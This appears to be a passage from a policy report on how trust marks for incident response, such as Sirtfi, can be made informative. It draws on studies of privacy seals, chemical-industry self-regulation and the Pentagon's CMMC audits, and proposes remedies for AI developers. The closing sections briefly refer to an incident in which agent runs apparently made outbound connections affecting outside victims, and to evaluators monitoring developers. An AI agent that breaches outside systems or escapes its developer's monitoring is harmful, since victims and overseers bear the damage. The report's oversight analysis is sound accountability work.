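A victim that asks developers to search their records has to trust their answers, and anyone relying on the Sirtfi mark has to trust it in the same way before any incident begins. Northfield and Westbrook had identical marks even though their patching and logging were very different. The value of such a mark depends on how often it goes to organisations that could not handle an incident.

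### What a cheap declaration tells

Suppose 200 organisations apply to join a framework. Half are capable, meaning that their staff could find and suspend a stolen account within a day of a warning. All 100 capable organisations attest that they meet the requirements, and so do 80 of the others, some carelessly and some because they misjudge themselves. The framework now has 180 members, of which 100 are capable. Self-attestation has raised a responder's chance of picking a capable organisation at random from 50% among applicants to about 56% among members.

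Now the framework sends every member a test message. Of the capable members, 95 answer. Of the 80 incapable members, 32 also answer, because answering an e-mail takes much less skill than dealing with a break-in. Of the 127 members that passed, 95 (about 75%) are capable.

Passing a check multiplies the odds that a member is capable by the ratio of the pass rate among capable members to the pass rate among the rest. For the declaration, the ratio is 100% to 80%, or 1.25. For the contact test, it is 95% to 40%, or about 2.4. If everyone passes, the ratio is 1 and a responder learns nothing from the result. InCommon's compulsory declaration must come close to this, although a mandate can still help if it prompts members to improve.

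The ratio can also fall below 1. Suppose that only 60 of the capable organisations attest, because security officers at the rest read all sixteen assertions and hesitate over one, while 80 incapable organisations tick the box without reading. Only 43% of members are then capable, against 67% of the organisations that did not attest, so a responder would do better to trust those without the mark.

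### Privacy seals

Privacy seals, the badges that websites display to reassure customers, had a similar problem. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new e-mail address in each form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal.

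TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide are the keenest to get the badge. The gap remained when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. The gap also seems to have developed as the scheme grew. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The 5.4% figure covers only members among the popular sites. To compare the two dates, Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

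TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. TRUSTe therefore did not approve everybody, but the seal is informative only if the rejected 12% were mostly the untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's rules gave it a better defence. They set no limit on how much e-mail a site could send, so SiteAdvisor was partly testing for things that TRUSTe had never promised. A service could similarly mistake the Sirtfi mark for proof of good security.

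Edelman also examined BBBOnLine, a rival issuer that assessed applicants in more detail. Only 3 of the 287 popular sites it certified were untrustworthy, but the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, certified sites appeared less trustworthy than uncertified ones, though this difference was not significant either. These results are weak evidence that stricter vetting works. The evidence that vetting is slow is stronger, since BBBOnLine had a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

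Adverse selection is probably weaker among universities. A spammer profits from a seal because it brings in victims, but a university without a working response team gains little from pretending to have one. It may want the mark for access to CERN, but it also benefits from being reachable, since others may need to warn it about its own stolen accounts. AI developers gain more from looking responsible to customers and legislators, so a mark for them might well attract companies that badly need the reputation.

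### The chemical industry's promise

Chemical companies in the 1980s had that need. Public opinion of the whole industry had fallen, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. In 1989 the American trade association created Responsible Care, which required members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for companies to reduce their pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

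King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), could check what followed because American factories had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government. They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility would normally emit for its size and line of business.

Firms that emitted more than expected were more likely to join, but members improved no faster than non-members. Some of King and Lenox's estimates suggest that members improved more slowly, though that result was no longer significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members were still improving. They may also have appeared to emit more at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

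The trade association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Responsible Care is a poor guide to whether Sirtfi members will maintain their contacts, because pollution mostly harms other people, while a dead contact address also harms its owner. It is a better guide to duties that burden one member and help another. For example, when Northfield searches its records for other victims, or keeps those records longer than it needs them, it does so for the benefit of the archive and the wiki. Members are more likely to neglect this work than their contacts, and the neglect is harder to notice.

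King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Their study depended on compulsory reporting, and incident response has nothing comparable. Nobody publishes how long each Sirtfi member took to warn the others, so a researcher could not repeat the study for Sirtfi.

They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees considered highly successful. The institute had few members and the backing of a regulator. It twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A framework for AI developers would also have few members, but AI developers compete fiercely, whereas regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators.

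The chemical industry eventually added outside checks. By 2002 it had responded to the research by saying that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which gives King's later views, cites a federal report that credited the research with helping to improve the programme. Publishing evidence of weak compliance may therefore have had some of the effect of a sanction.

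### Who keeps a promise

Some organisations follow through on voluntary commitments. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that promised to regulate themselves were more likely to do so when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their word.

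*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators relaxed their scrutiny of them. It found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records and none among those with more problematic ones.

The findings suggest that a trust framework should keep monitoring members after they join, which Sirtfi's registrars do little of. They also suggest that past conduct is more informative than a declaration. A member that ignored two contact tests deserves an early audit, as does an AI developer that took weeks to notify a victim. The comparison is imperfect because the inspectors in these studies had legal powers, but a framework can record who responded to a contact test without such powers.

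Outsiders can also monitor practice. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* quotes Short as saying that activists "can provide another set of eyeballs". Transluce was an outside observer of this kind in the Canadian library case.

### The Pentagon's outside audits

The US Defense Department introduced its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to require outside assessments across the defence industry instead of relying on contractors' own word. A 2021 revision cut the programme's five levels to three and let many more contractors assess themselves, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*.

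Phase 1 of the US Department of Defense's CMMC programme began on 10 November 2025 and requires only self-assessments. Phase 2 would have started a year later, with accredited assessors certifying contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information, but the department suspended it on 13 July 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that contracting officers were told in a 3 September memo to remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts. The programme therefore remains in Phase 1. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force reviewing the programme had outlined several short- and medium-term changes by 27 October.

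Cost was the main reason for the pause. The department cited estimates that certification cost a small business $593,800 if it needed an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it could assess itself. If the two groups are comparable, roughly two-thirds of the expense comes from meeting and documenting the requirements rather than from the outside assessment. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that some suppliers told Reuters the costs and the long wait for an audit were making them reconsider defence work. The department also acknowledged "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

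Even without Phase 2, a contractor's self-assessment is stronger evidence of real practice than a Sirtfi declaration. The government still assesses selected contractors itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. A contractor that overstates its compliance also risks liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Skadden warned in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) that the pause had, if anything, increased this risk.

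Liability can make a declaration informative without any test. If fear of a penalty cut the number of incapable applicants that attest from 80 to 30 in the earlier example, 100 of 130 members (77%) would be capable, a slightly higher share than with the contact test. The penalty might also deter some capable organisations, particularly if the requirements are as vague as Sirtfi's.

Buyers can keep requiring a standard after the government relaxes it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which only 23.3% of prime contractors were relaxing the CMMC Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors. The survey came from Redspin, which sells assessments and so has an interest in the result. CERN and the other research services that the UK federation names can similarly require universities to meet a standard.

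CMMC mainly shows the problems with large audits, rather than with auditing itself. It covers a contractor's protection of sensitive information in general, which is much broader than incident response. An auditor who only needed to check a contact, some logs and the authority to suspend an account could probably finish in a couple of days. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, called compliance a "point in time check", and this applies to a short audit too, since the contact may leave the following week.

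### Seven remedies

The table compares the measures that could make a mark more informative. The costs are this report's own estimates.

| Remedy | What it can establish | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact test | Someone reads the messages | A few minutes per member | Incapable teams can pass |
| Joint exercise | Staff can investigate and work with outsiders | Weeks of planning, and hours or days for each team | Reaches few teams, mostly willing ones |
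| Published self-assessment | How a member claims to meet each assertion | A few days of writing | Attackers can read it, and nobody checks it |
| Peer sponsorship | Established teams know the applicant | Sponsors' time and travel | Favours insiders, and is awkward among competitors |
| Sampled audit | Whether selected members' claims are true | About two days for each audit | Most members never face one |
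| Expiry date | Someone still makes the claim | Almost nothing | Renewal may be another unread tick |
| Expulsion | Breaking the rules has a price | Disruption for other members | Organisers seldom dare to use it |

Contact tests should come first because they take little effort. They could also reveal more than they do now if, for example, a tester logged in to a few services with a test account at Northfield, then asked Northfield's security contact when the account was active and which services it used. An answer would show that the contact works, that Northfield keeps usable logs, and that the person who reads the mail can access them.

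Joint exercises are better evidence of ability than contact tests. Suppose the 127 organisations that passed the contact test take part in one, and 76 of the 95 capable organisations succeed, along with 8 of the 32 incapable ones. About 90% of those that succeed are capable. But 24 of the original 100 capable organisations have now failed either the contact test or the exercise, perhaps because a key person was on holiday. InCommon's exercises are also so small that most of its members would wait a very long time to take part.

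Publishing self-assessments would deter organisations from ticking boxes carelessly, because someone has to write down how the organisation meets each assertion. SAFIRE's 2017 self-assessment shows how useful a candid one can be. Circulating self-assessments only among members would keep them from most attackers and might make them more candid.

Sponsorship, which FIRST and Trusted Introducer use, is informative only if sponsors risk something. A framework could re-examine the sponsors when a team they recommended fails badly. This would discourage sponsoring friends as a favour, but it would also make cautious teams reluctant to sponsor anyone.

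A sampled audit can estimate how many Sirtfi marks are accurate, which nobody currently knows. If auditors visited 60 of 3,000 members at random and 12 failed, the estimated failure rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. At two days each, the visits would take 120 working days, or about half a year's work for one person.

Audits on that scale would not deter much. Suppose a member saves $20,000 a year by neglecting the requirements and faces a 2% chance of an audit. Losing the mark would have to cost it $1 million to cancel out the expected savings, and few universities would lose that much. Among thirty AI developers and platforms, auditors could visit ten a year, and a loss of $60,000 would then be enough. The framework should choose the auditors and pay them from members' fees. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site, which gave it a financial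 reason not to refuse one.

Expiry dates take little effort to add, but renewal should require some evidence. If a member can renew by clicking a button, the renewal is as uninformative as the original declaration. The framework could instead renew a mark for a year whenever the member's contact responds to a test. Conscientious members would avoid the paperwork, and abandoned marks would lapse.

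Trust frameworks have a poor record of expelling members. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years, and InCommon was similarly reluctant to remove unresponsive services. It would be easier to remove an organisation's mark but keep its contact in the register. The organisation would lose any access that depends on the mark, and responders could still write to it.

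### Small organisations

The main objection is that stricter entry requirements exclude the organisations that responders most need to reach. If the framework in the example admitted only those that succeeded in the exercise, it would have 84 members instead of 180. Of the 96 it turned away, 72 are incapable, and these are the most likely to have an intruder without knowing it. Nobody would have a contact address for them. Small suppliers considered leaving defence work over CMMC, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

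Membership tiers largely meet the objection. Every organisation could publish a contact, whatever its abilities. The register could then show separately whether each organisation attests to the requirements, when it last answered a test, and whether an auditor has visited. An archive with medical data could require an audit, while one with star charts could accept self-attestation. A responder could also see which members would probably need help and call them first.

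Tiers can still exclude people if too many services require the highest one. CMMC also had levels, but they did not prevent the complaints, because the contract determined which level a contractor had to meet. A published list of members in the lowest tier would also help attackers, so only other members should see the details.

Small organisations also need a way to reach higher tiers. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) describes how EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked the Defense Department for more flexible requirements and better access to its compliance experts. A federation could offer something similar by running a shared response team. A college with one administrator could then qualify for a higher tier by sharing the team with ten others.

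For AI, a member's tier should depend partly on how much harm it could do to the others. A developer that runs thousands of agents should face an audit even if it does not want one. A small hosting platform is more likely to be the victim, and the other members may need only a working contact from it.

### Outside checks on AI developers

Outside checks are beginning to reach AI developers through state measures, including Illinois SB 315 and California's registry of auditors, and through the independent auditors promised in the White House accord. Any register of auditors raises the same questions as a register of members. If auditors could join by describing their own qualifications, verification would still depend on self-attestation, in this case by the auditors.

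An auditor could also approve a developer's safety policies without learning whether anyone answers its emergency number. An audit of incident response should therefore include a call to that number at night. The auditor could then pick an outbound connection from the network logs and ask staff to identify the agent run that made it. Comparing when staff recognised past incidents with when they told the victims would take an afternoon and might reveal more about the developer's practice than its policies do.

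The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei has proposed would have ongoing access, which could avoid the weakness of a one-time check. They might notice that a monitoring alert had gone unanswered, or that staff had restarted an evaluation before anyone searched for outside victims. Their usefulness would depend on what the developer let them examine. OpenAI, for example, limited METR and Redwood to one week of the Hugging Face incident.

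An evaluator who discovers a break-in would also need permission to report it, because evaluators usually work under confidentiality agreements. The developer's lawyers might want time before they contact a victim, so the access agreement could let the evaluator write directly to the victim's security contact if the developer has not done so within three days.
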